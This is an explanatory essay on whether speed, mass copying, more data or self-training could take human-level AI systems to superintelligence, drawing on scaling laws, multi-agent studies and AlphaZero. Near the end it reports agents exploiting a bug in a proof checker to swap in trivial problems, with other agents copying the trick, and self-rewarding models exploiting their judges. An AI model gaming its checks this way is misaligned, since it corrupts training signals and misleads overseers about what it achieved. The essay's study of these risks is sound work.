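A better model often needs less thinking. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to get the same score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations of computer use, the new model succeeded at 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 65.7% in about 75 minutes. In some kinds of work, though, taking fewer steps lowers quality. On a set of tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task where GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Artificial Analysis rated its results slightly lower.

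A system running 14 times faster could answer in 19 seconds instead of 265, or do 14 times as much reasoning in the original time. Based on the evidence from these models, the extra reasoning would improve the answers modestly at first, then very little.

### Waiting time and Amdahl's law

Research also involves waiting for things that don't speed up when the researcher does. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967. He was concerned with programs that run on many processors, but the same formula applies to any job of which only a part gets faster:

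S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part being sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a project takes the example researcher 100 days. It spends 90 of them thinking, which includes reading, planning, writing code and analysing results, and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If it thinks 10 times as fast, the thinking takes 9 days and the waiting still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and goes 5.3 times as fast. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total to 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. No increase in thinking speed can make the project go 10 times as fast, because the 10 days of waiting remain. If half of the original time had been waiting, the project could never go more than twice as fast.

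Ultrafast mode lets GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 14 times as fast as in standard mode, but when Cerebras tested it on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, the model finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that writing had taken about 88% of the original time and other things, such as running tools, had taken the remaining 12%. Even an infinitely fast chip would then have sped up the tasks by a factor of less than nine. These percentages are rough, because the model may not have written at the maximum speed all the time. The model could do these tasks entirely on a computer, but a project in a biology laboratory would involve much more waiting.

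The waiting time isn't always fixed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the software its agents use to operate computers, and it reports that the new model and software together let agents finish a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI also says its researchers usually start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. It expects Ultrafast mode to allow several rounds in one working day, though it gives no measurements.

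A fast researcher could also work on other projects while it waits for experiments. In the example with thinking 100 times as fast, each project takes 0.9 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting. With enough equipment to run many experiments at once, the researcher could finish a project every 0.9 days, even though each would still take 10.9 days from start to finish. Amdahl's law limits how soon a given project can end, but the researcher can still complete more projects in a year. Sotala mentions a similar point by the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of solving the old ones sooner. Working in parallel helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If a drug trial takes three years and researchers need its result to design the next one, two trials take at least six years.

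### Would a fast mediocre mind still be mediocre?

Chalmers's view that speed alone adds no intelligence is intuitively appealing. A dog that thought a thousand times as fast would still not learn algebra. By the same reasoning, a competent but unoriginal researcher who ran a thousand times as fast would produce much more research, but of the same kind.

The usual reply is that such speed would itself be a superhuman ability. At 100 times human speed, the example researcher could do a year's thinking in less than four days and a 40-year career's worth in about five months, which no human can do. For some purposes, a competent answer this week is more useful than an excellent one next year, as when responding to an epidemic or finding a software flaw before an attacker does. Sotala calculates that even a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year, and argues that it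 would outcompete any equally skilled mind with the same resources.

Speed can also help with problems that look too hard, as long as success isn't impossible. Suppose the researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem in a week-long attempt, and each attempt is independent. At 100 times the speed, it can make 100 such attempts in a week, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and much harder for a theory in economics. If the chance is zero, as with the dog, more attempts achieve nothing. The objection therefore applies to problems that need an idea the system could never have, but not to those that mainly need persistence. Nobody knows how many important problems are of each kind.

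The reply also tends to assume that the fast researcher learns from its work. A person who spends ten years on a subject usually becomes an expert in it. Unless its developers trained it further on its work, a model would have only a very long set of notes after ten years of thinking, because its weights would not change. The small gains from longer reasoning suggest that present models don't improve indefinitely just by continuing to think, although those tests lasted minutes rather than years.

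Even if every hour of thinking were useful, speed alone would leave the example researcher far short of ASI by Genewein and colleagues' standard, which calls for about 200,000 times its output. Because computers don't tire as brains do, the system could work all 8,760 hours of the year instead of a typical employee's 2,000 or so. Combined with a 14-fold increase in speed, that would give it about 61 working years per year. It would still need to be more than 3,000 times as productive per working year, and any time spent waiting would raise that figure.

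## What could a million copies do that one could not?

Even at the highest speeds of 2026, one copy of the example researcher would fall short of superintelligence by a factor of thousands. Its owner could also run a million copies, which would easily supply the missing working hours, but many of those hours would be wasted.

### What a copy contains

The owner only has to load the weights into the memory of more chips to start another copy. The new copy can do everything the original learned in training, but it has no record of the work the original has done since. To transfer that record, the owner also has to copy the notes and files in the scaffold, and the working state. The working state is the text of the current task so far and the intermediate results that the chips store to avoid processing that text again.

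A copy made with all of these carries on from exactly where the original was. Genewein and colleagues compare this to duplicating a person's lifetime experience along with their DNA, and add that an owner can halt a copy and resume it later. If the example researcher spent a month mastering the literature on a disease, its owner could make 50 copies and give each a different hypothesis to test, whereas a human laboratory would have to pay 50 people to read the same papers.

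The owner pays for the training and the month of reading once, then pays only for the computing time each extra worker uses. Copies that start from the same long text need less computing time, because the chips can reuse the stored results for all of them. Artificial Analysis cites this reuse as one reason that serving agents is a different engineering problem from serving chat.

### How many copies could run at once

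A rough count divides the calculation that the chips can do by the calculation that each copy needs:

copies = (chips × operations per second × share in use) / (operations per token × tokens per second)

For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would together do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if they achieved 20% of their maximum speed. A model with 200 billion weights needs two operations per weight, or 4 × 10¹¹ operations, to write a token, so it uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second to write 50 tokens a second. The chips could therefore run one million copies at that speed, or ten per chip.

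These numbers are all hypothetical, and the answer is only as reliable as the guess about the model's size. If human-level ability took 100 times as many operations per token, the same chips would run 10,000 copies. *Counting AGIs*, an earlier estimate of this kind, points out that the world would be virtually unchanged just after AGI's invention if AGI were expensive enough to run.

The example's guess of 100,000 chips is modest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1.5 million of its GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The example would use about 3% of those 3.4 million chips.

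Capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. If the owner's capacity grew at the same rate, a million copies would become 4.6 million after one year and about 21 million after two, though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

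Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole world. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve. By their estimate, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Because agents work nights and weekends, those using the best models would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Li and Bye compare only hours, not the quality of the work, and they warn that slow data centre construction could delay the chips' use.

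Chips also produce far more total work when they run many copies than when they run one copy quickly. In the extreme case Erdil calculated, where 48 chips serve a single user, the owner gives up 348 copies to get one that is twice as fast.

A million copies of the example researcher, each working all 8,760 hours of the year, would do about 4.4 million working years per year. That is 22 times the 200,000 working years that the strict definition of ASI requires. If quantity were all that mattered, they could waste 95% of their time and still do enough work.

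### Why output grows more slowly than numbers

With twice the workers, machines and land, a car maker can always make twice as many cars by doing the same thing twice. Research doesn't work this way, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains. Ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once, so a second team that produces the same blueprint has added almost nothing. Trammell argues that models of technological development have neglected how well researchers can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. This matters for growth models of automated AI research, such as the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

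Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work, since they have the same knowledge and tend to think of the same idea first. A coordinator can give them different topics, but a field may not have a million promising topics at any one time.

Some work also has to happen in order. Amdahl's formula applies to copies as well as speed, if s now stands for the number of copies sharing the divisible part of a project. The table shows how much sooner the project would finish.

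| Share of the work that copies can divide | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 999 times |

Even if copies could divide 99.9% of the work on a project, going from a thousand copies to a million would only double the speed. The extra copies would be more useful on other projects.

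Coordinating the copies also takes work. If every copy communicates with every other, ten copies form 45 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. A hierarchy avoids most of this communication. If each coordinator handles 100 copies, a million workers need 10,000 coordinators, 100 more above them and one at the top, which adds only about 1% to the workforce. But a coordinator that condenses 100 reports into one has to leave out most of their contents, which may include details that another team needs.

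Identical copies also make identical mistakes. If 101 independent advisers each had a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 had learned the same false fact from the same textbook, the vote would simply repeat it. Copies aren't quite that uniform, since models choose tokens partly at random and the owner can give each copy different instructions. Their errors are still related, and a standard statistical formula shows how much this matters. When the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of N copies is only as good as averaging

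N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent estimates, and a million are worth ten.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this, using a small trial to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. The title refers to the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. Adding agents still helps when β, one of the method's two parameters, is positive, but the team has reached a hard limit when β is close to zero. Developers can use the same trial to see whether a mixture of different models, or a separate checker, raises that limit.

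The problem may extend beyond any one owner's copies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that when researchers everywhere use the same or similar models, their ideas become more alike, which could slow science even as each researcher gets more done.

These losses are smallest when the work divides into independent pieces and each result is easy to check. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Copies can search different parts of such a program with little communication. Having many copies also helps, as speed does, when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. A million independent attempts at a proof would almost certainly include a success even if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance.

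### Experiments with teams of agents

In the largest controlled comparison of teams with single agents, teams sometimes did much better and sometimes much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. One design was a single agent. In the other four, agents worked separately and pooled their results, reported to a coordinator, talked to each other directly, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to each other. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

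On financial analysis, a team of agents with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 30 to about 54. This work suits a team because different agents can study different parts of a company's records. On web browsing, agents that talked to each other did 9.2% better than a single agent. But on a planning task set in a game, where each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

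The experiment also shows where the losses come from. A team has to compress what its agents have seen into messages, while a single agent keeps it all in one memory. When agents worked separately, no other agent caught their mistakes, and errors in individual steps grew 17.2-fold by the final result. A coordinator that checked the work held this to 4.4-fold. Using a team also tended to lower scores on tasks where one agent already scored above 45%, because there was less to gain and the coordination overhead was just as large. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, but it picks the best design for 87% of the cases they held back to test it.

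Smaller studies mostly agree that teams are easy to overrate. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent did at least as well as the teams, unless it had trouble using all the text in its context. Many of the gains that earlier studies credited to teamwork may therefore have come from extra computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) likewise holds that choosing a team over a single agent needs to be justified by evidence.

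*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to the case of identical copies, since it built every team from one model. As teams grew, those with enough to gain from co-operation improved at first and then got worse, while their token use rose with the square of the team's size. On logic problems, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, by 27.45%, mostly because the extra agents gave it more inconsistent arguments to reconcile. On some fact-recall tasks, performance fell at first and then partly recovered, because larger teams had more varied knowledge to draw on.

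Some teams have clearly succeeded. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that a coordinator with a few specialised assistants, all running on small models, could beat much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools. This may not conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that coordination overhead hurts tool-heavy work, because they compared a team with a single agent running the same model, not a larger one. The team of small models also restricted communication between its members. Its results depended mainly on the coordinator, and letting the assistants reason at length helped little or even did harm.

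The equal-budget experiments show whether a fixed amount of computation is better used on one agent or several. The owner of a million copies has a different problem, because one agent can't make good use of a million agents' worth of computation. Once longer reasoning stops improving the answers, the owner can use the remaining computation only by running more copies. Experiments with eight agents provide little evidence about how an organisation of a million would perform, except that its structure would matter a great deal.

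### How copies could pool what they learn

When a human researcher discovers that a laboratory technique is unreliable, colleagues have to hear or read about it. Copies of an AI could also read records of what other copies saw and did, or developers could use those records for further training.

However, records can mislead if they leave out the reason for an action. For example, one copy might skip a calibration step because a technician has told it that the instrument is already calibrated. If the record shows only the skipped step and the good result, another copy may conclude that the step is unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that watching someone else's decisions may not provide enough information to learn how to make them.

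The other method works directly on the weights. Training calculates a small change to each weight from each example. Suppose three identical copies learn from different experiments, and the changes calculated for one weight are +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01. A central computer can average these and send a change of +0.01 to all three. When it does this for every weight, each copy gets some of what the others learned. The copies need matching weights because a weight in the same position may have unrelated functions in two different models.

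Developers already average updates across many chips during training. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, describes how they could keep doing this across copies of a model after its release, an argument he credits to the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. If a million copies each talked to a user for an hour and then pooled their updates, the model would learn from 114 years of conversation in that hour. Steinhardt expects learning in parallel to be nearly as efficient, because training already uses batches of millions of examples. The gains shrink beyond a certain batch size, when further examples mostly repeat what the others have shown.

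Deployed models don't learn this way now, because their weights stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the ingredients researchers are still trying to add. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. A developer would also need a reliable way to tell which experiences to learn from, since most conversations don't end with a score. The developer would have to keep customers' secrets out of the weights and stop malicious users from teaching the model falsehoods. It would also have to find a way to test a model that changed every hour, since one bad update would reach every copy at once.

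Agents can already store notes for other agents to look up, which avoids most of these difficulties. A copy can learn from a note that a technique is unreliable, but reading a note is a poor substitute for practice when learning a skill. Averaging the copies' weight updates would spread skills too, but it would keep the copies identical, so they would continue to share their blind spots.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

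Steinhardt made his forecast in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. He reasoned that training a model takes so much computing power that whoever trained it can also run many copies. The computation that trained GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at the speed of human thought. He expected the figure for a leading model in 2030 to be 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. From this he concluded that at least a million copies could learn in parallel, gaining about 2,500 years of experience a day.

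Jacob Steinhardt's central forecast was that models in 2030 would write five times as fast as people think, or about 1,900 words a minute. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already writing about 3,000. His figure of a million copies also seems low compared with Li and Bye's estimate, although theirs covers the whole world and his covers a single developer.

Steinhardt also saw reliability as a main limit. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and he guessed that by 2030 they would work for several human-equivalent days before they needed correction. Claude Fable 5.1 now averages 78,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting. Pooled learning has made the least visible progress of anything in the forecast. Many copies exist, but each one's experience changes at most its own notes, and it reaches the weights only if the developer later uses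 it to train a model.

### Could a group of human-level systems be superintelligent?

Genewein and colleagues regard collectives of AI systems as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and they think a large organisation of human-level systems might do the same on a far greater scale. Such an organisation could become what philosophers call a group agent, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. Their example is a fully automated corporation.

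The members could co-ordinate through a market, buying and selling services, with prices guiding them to the most valuable work. Nobody would have to design the whole system, which might become too complex for any participant to understand. Alternatively, a central planner could direct copies of a single model. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can talk to only a few people a day. An AI chief executive could talk to almost every employee, so less information would be lost between layers.

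Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups to two main sources, parallel work and a diversity of specialists. Copying a model provides parallel work, but they consider it an open question whether copies of one model can provide the diversity, since the specialists in current AI teams are often the same generalist with different instructions. The owner could instead train a thousand different specialists and make a thousand copies of each. That would cost more than copying a single model, and the specialists could no longer simply average their updates.

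Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. The strict definition of ASI partly supports this doubt, because it covers virtually every task and sets a deadline of about a year. A million copies could probably meet that deadline when auditing software or searching for proofs, but they could not meet it on a problem that needs ten rounds of year-long experiments, each designed from the results of the last.

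It is harder to judge how much copies would help with problems that need a new idea. A field often owes its biggest advances to a few very unusual people, who can be found among tens of thousands of human experts but not among a million copies of one competent researcher.

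## Can more data take a system beyond the people it learned from?

A million copies of one competent researcher all have the same gaps in their knowledge and ability. Further training could fill some of those gaps in every copy, because they all run from the same weights. The obvious training data is more human writing, but each addition helps less than the last, and the supply is limited. A system can also learn from its own attempts at problems, which has already taken some systems far beyond any person, though only in certain kinds of work.

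### Why more text of the same kind helps less each time

Developers judge pre-training by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token on average. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

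L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a writer could always have chosen a different word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from having limited text. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team trained to test its conclusions. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and learned from four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

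The team's value for β was 0.28, so ten times the data divides the third term by about 1.9 (10^0.28). Halving the term takes about 12 times the data.

Later fits give somewhat different values of β. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and got 0.37, which means that ten times the data divides the term by 2.3. The original team's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a β of 0.35 for a different collection of text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the same formula to two newer sets of models and got values from 0.24 to 0.36.

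The table applies the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to a model with 70 billion weights, the size of Chinchilla. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gives to the actual next token.

| Training tokens | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.075 | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.93 | 14.5% |
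| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.90 | 15.0% |

The first tenfold increase adds 0.6 percentage points and the second adds 0.3. A small change in loss can still matter, because most tokens are easy to predict and the improvement may come from a few difficult ones. But the formula measures only how well a model predicts human writing, not how good it is at research.

The formula is also unreliable far outside the range of the experiments. Videau and colleagues found that increasing the number of weights and the amount of text together lowers the loss by more than the formula predicts, because it treats their effects as independent. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) compared versions of the formula that matched four published sets of results at least as well as the standard fit did. When extended to much larger models, these versions gave estimates of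 the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. All the versions have diminishing returns, but using them to predict results for a model a few hundred times larger is mostly guesswork.

### The supply of human text

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase weights and text in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this from α and β being about equal, in which case the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the budget. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a budget 100 times as large calls for ten times the weights and ten times the text. The supply of text is not keeping up with compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for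 pre-training quadruples.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when developers would run out of text for training. They put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, though it could be a quarter of that or four times as much. After allowing for poor-quality pages and some repetition during training, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion. Llama 3's training set, one of the largest known at the time, had 15 trillion tokens, and training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training set would use the whole stock in about three and a half years. The full forecast has a median of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. It moves about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

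Other human sources would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, while seriously harming privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers can also get more out of the text they have, most simply by repeating it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fall quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by putting a much stronger penalty on large weights and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with both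 techniques, models need about a fifth as much text to reach the same loss. They also trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. Most of these experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the saving may differ for a leading model.

A third option is synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's training text were synthetic, including worked solutions to 250 million mathematics problems. The developers' main difficulty was keeping the text varied, because a model that writes trillions of tokens tends to repeat a few patterns. They built each request by combining independent features at random, which gave 66 billion possible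 requests for programming tasks alone. They also based some of the text on real documents.

They didn't check most of this material. They reasoned that a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would lose more than it gained.

Small-scale experiments also support the use of synthetic text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gave models a tenth of the recommended amount of human text, plus synthetic text based on it. Models with 1.1 and 2 billion weights did better on this mix than on an equal amount of fresh human text. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a model with 600 million weights learned more from an entirely synthetic collection than from web pages.

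These methods help a model learn more thoroughly from what people already know. A rewritten chemistry paper may be easier to learn from than the original, but it contains no new measurements.

### Training on a model's own writing

A million copies of a human-level AI, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day and match the whole effective stock of human text in about 70 days. Their owner would have enough text, but training the next version on all of it could make that version worse.

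Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original text is about a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease. In that case the successor can't learn about it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the successor's writing. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts.

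Experiments have shown this kind of decline in language models. Genewein and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models degenerate when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Villalobos and colleagues describe the resulting text as increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) answered that the decline depends on discarding the human data. If developers keep the original text and add the synthetic text to it, the models don't degenerate. In the example, the sentences about the disease would stay in the training set, although they would make up a smaller share of it each time. Developers have no reason to delete their human text, so they can avoid this kind of collapse, but doing so only keeps a model from getting worse.

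### How a system can improve on its own first answers

To get better, a system needs training data that is better than what it would normally write. It can make such data in four steps:

1. Search. The system attempts a problem many times, or reasons about it for longer than usual.
2. Check. Something other than the system's own confidence, such as a program that verifies proofs, tests each attempt.
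3. Keep. The developer saves the attempts that pass and discards the rest.
4. Retrain. Training on the saved attempts makes the system more likely to produce answers like them straight away.

Suppose the example researcher has a 2% chance of proving a certain kind of theorem in one attempt. In 200 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of at least one success. After training on such successes for many theorems, it might succeed 30% of the time on its first attempt. It might now also have a 2% chance of proving harder theorems that were once hopeless, and the process can repeat with those. Running the system faster or in more copies allows more attempts, but only retraining makes the gain permanent.

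The process depends heavily on the check, especially when correct answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are right, and the check passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then the share of saved attempts that are right is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

So five out of six saved examples would be wrong. If the check passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, 91% of the saved examples would be right. Correct answers get rarer as the problems get harder, so the check has to get stricter.

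### AlphaZero

The clearest success of this process is AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's approach from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It started with random play and was given only the rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours and defeated a world-champion program in each.

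Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can find even better moves.

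Three conditions made this possible. The rules are exact, so a program can work out precisely what each move leads to. Every finished game has a certain result. And simulated games cost almost nothing, so AlphaZero could play enormous numbers of them. Few of the example researcher's subjects meet all three:

| Work | Exact rules | Certain result | Cheap simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
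| Formal proofs | Yes | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | Yes |
| Programming | Yes | Only as far as the tests go | Usually |
| Drug development | No | After long trials, and not always | No |
| Choosing a research topic | No | Perhaps after years | No |

The drug researcher also needs data from the physical world, which no amount of play can supply.

AlphaZero's method was much more general than the skill it produced. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well. The developers had to train a separate network for each game.

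### Verifiable rewards and practice environments

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models. In chess, a system can play against itself and the rules determine the result, but for most other work somebody has to write the tasks and the checks. Developers therefore build or buy practice environments. One might contain a simulated office computer with files and email, a task such as correcting a budget, and a program that scores the result.

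*K2-Horizon* describes how this training works for its largest, 375-billion-weight model. The developers made five specialists from it, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions the model can't answer. Each specialist practised with tools such as a search engine, a place to run code or a simulated customer. A verifier scored the outcomes, and training favoured the behaviour that succeeded. The developers then merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. Developers can therefore train copies of the same model on different skills, then combine much of what the copies learned.

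Epoch AI reports in its newsletter that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these practice environments. It also suggests that better data may explain most of the efficiency gains that people usually credit to better algorithms, though it doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

AI can also help write the practice tasks. *FrontierSmith* (2026) presents a system that turns ordinary programming problems into open-ended ones, which have many possible solutions that a program can score. After practising on these machine-made problems, a model with 9 billion weights scored 10.6 on a test of open-ended problems. It scored 11.2 after practising on human-written problems from the same collection as the test, and 5.4 after practising on the ordinary problems. A model with 27 billion weights scored higher after practising on the machine-made problems than after practising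 on the human-written ones. At least in programming, a shortage of human-written exercises may not hold AI back for long.

More practice also gives a system more opportunities to find faults in the check. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others adopted the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no way to stop it. If developers had used the checker's verdicts as training rewards, they would have trained the system to cheat.

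### Do the gains carry over to work that no computer can check?

Most of the example researcher's value lies in work that can't be checked quickly and with certainty, such as deciding whether an explanation is convincing or whether a question is worth a year's effort. If practice on proofs and programs improved this work too, developers could keep improving the whole system. If not, they would get a researcher that is superhuman at some tasks and competent at the rest.

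Some evidence suggests that skills carry over between subjects where computers can check the answers. The K2-Horizon developers got better results training their smaller models to program when the models had already practised mathematics. Habits such as splitting a problem into parts and looking for contradictions are useful in both subjects and might also help with a historical argument or a business plan.

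The evidence is less encouraging for work that can't be checked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. It ranks checks from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement with better checks. Models that reward themselves often learn to exploit weaknesses in their own judging.

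One study in the survey shows what can go wrong with a weak check. Nine models revised literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. A system that improves in this way could easily learn to write a more polished research paper with the same flawed conclusion. But the models only revised their drafts, so the study doesn't test whether months of practice on mathematics would make a model a better translator.

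The performance of leading models also suggests that transfer is limited. In 2026, AI helped to solve famous mathematical problems but still did Epoch AI's everyday research work less well than an employee would. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the models also differ from human researchers in memory, perception and experience on the job.

Developers could try to make more work checkable. A panel of experts might write detailed marking criteria for an economics paper, and another model could apply them. This would probably raise the quality of ordinary papers, but a model applying criteria based on current expert opinion could mark down a paper that was right where the experts were wrong. Chen and colleagues add that someone still has to choose which questions are worth answering, since no verifier does this.

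Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, today's models may be excellent at combining human concepts but unable to form the new ones that major discoveries need.

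The thought experiment sets AI a harder test than it first appears to, because no person of that time could have reached general relativity from books either. People reached it over centuries, by making instruments, observing the world and testing each other's ideas.

### Learning after deployment

People keep learning from their work, and a system that did the same could keep gathering data that nobody had written down. Chen and colleagues sort current methods by how long the learning lasts. When a model revises its answer, the improvement lasts only until the task ends. Test-time training adjusts the weights to suit the current question or session, and the changes usually last no longer than that session. Changes to the scaffold, such as new notes, tools and written procedures, can accumulate indefinitely.

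Only the last of these resembles a career's worth of experience, and it doesn't change the weights. For now, lasting changes to the weights come in batches, when a developer trains the next version on selected records of its models' work. Developers have plenty of material to choose from. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. Retraining can also be quick. Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, so a developer might manage an update every few weeks if it could select and test the material quickly enough.

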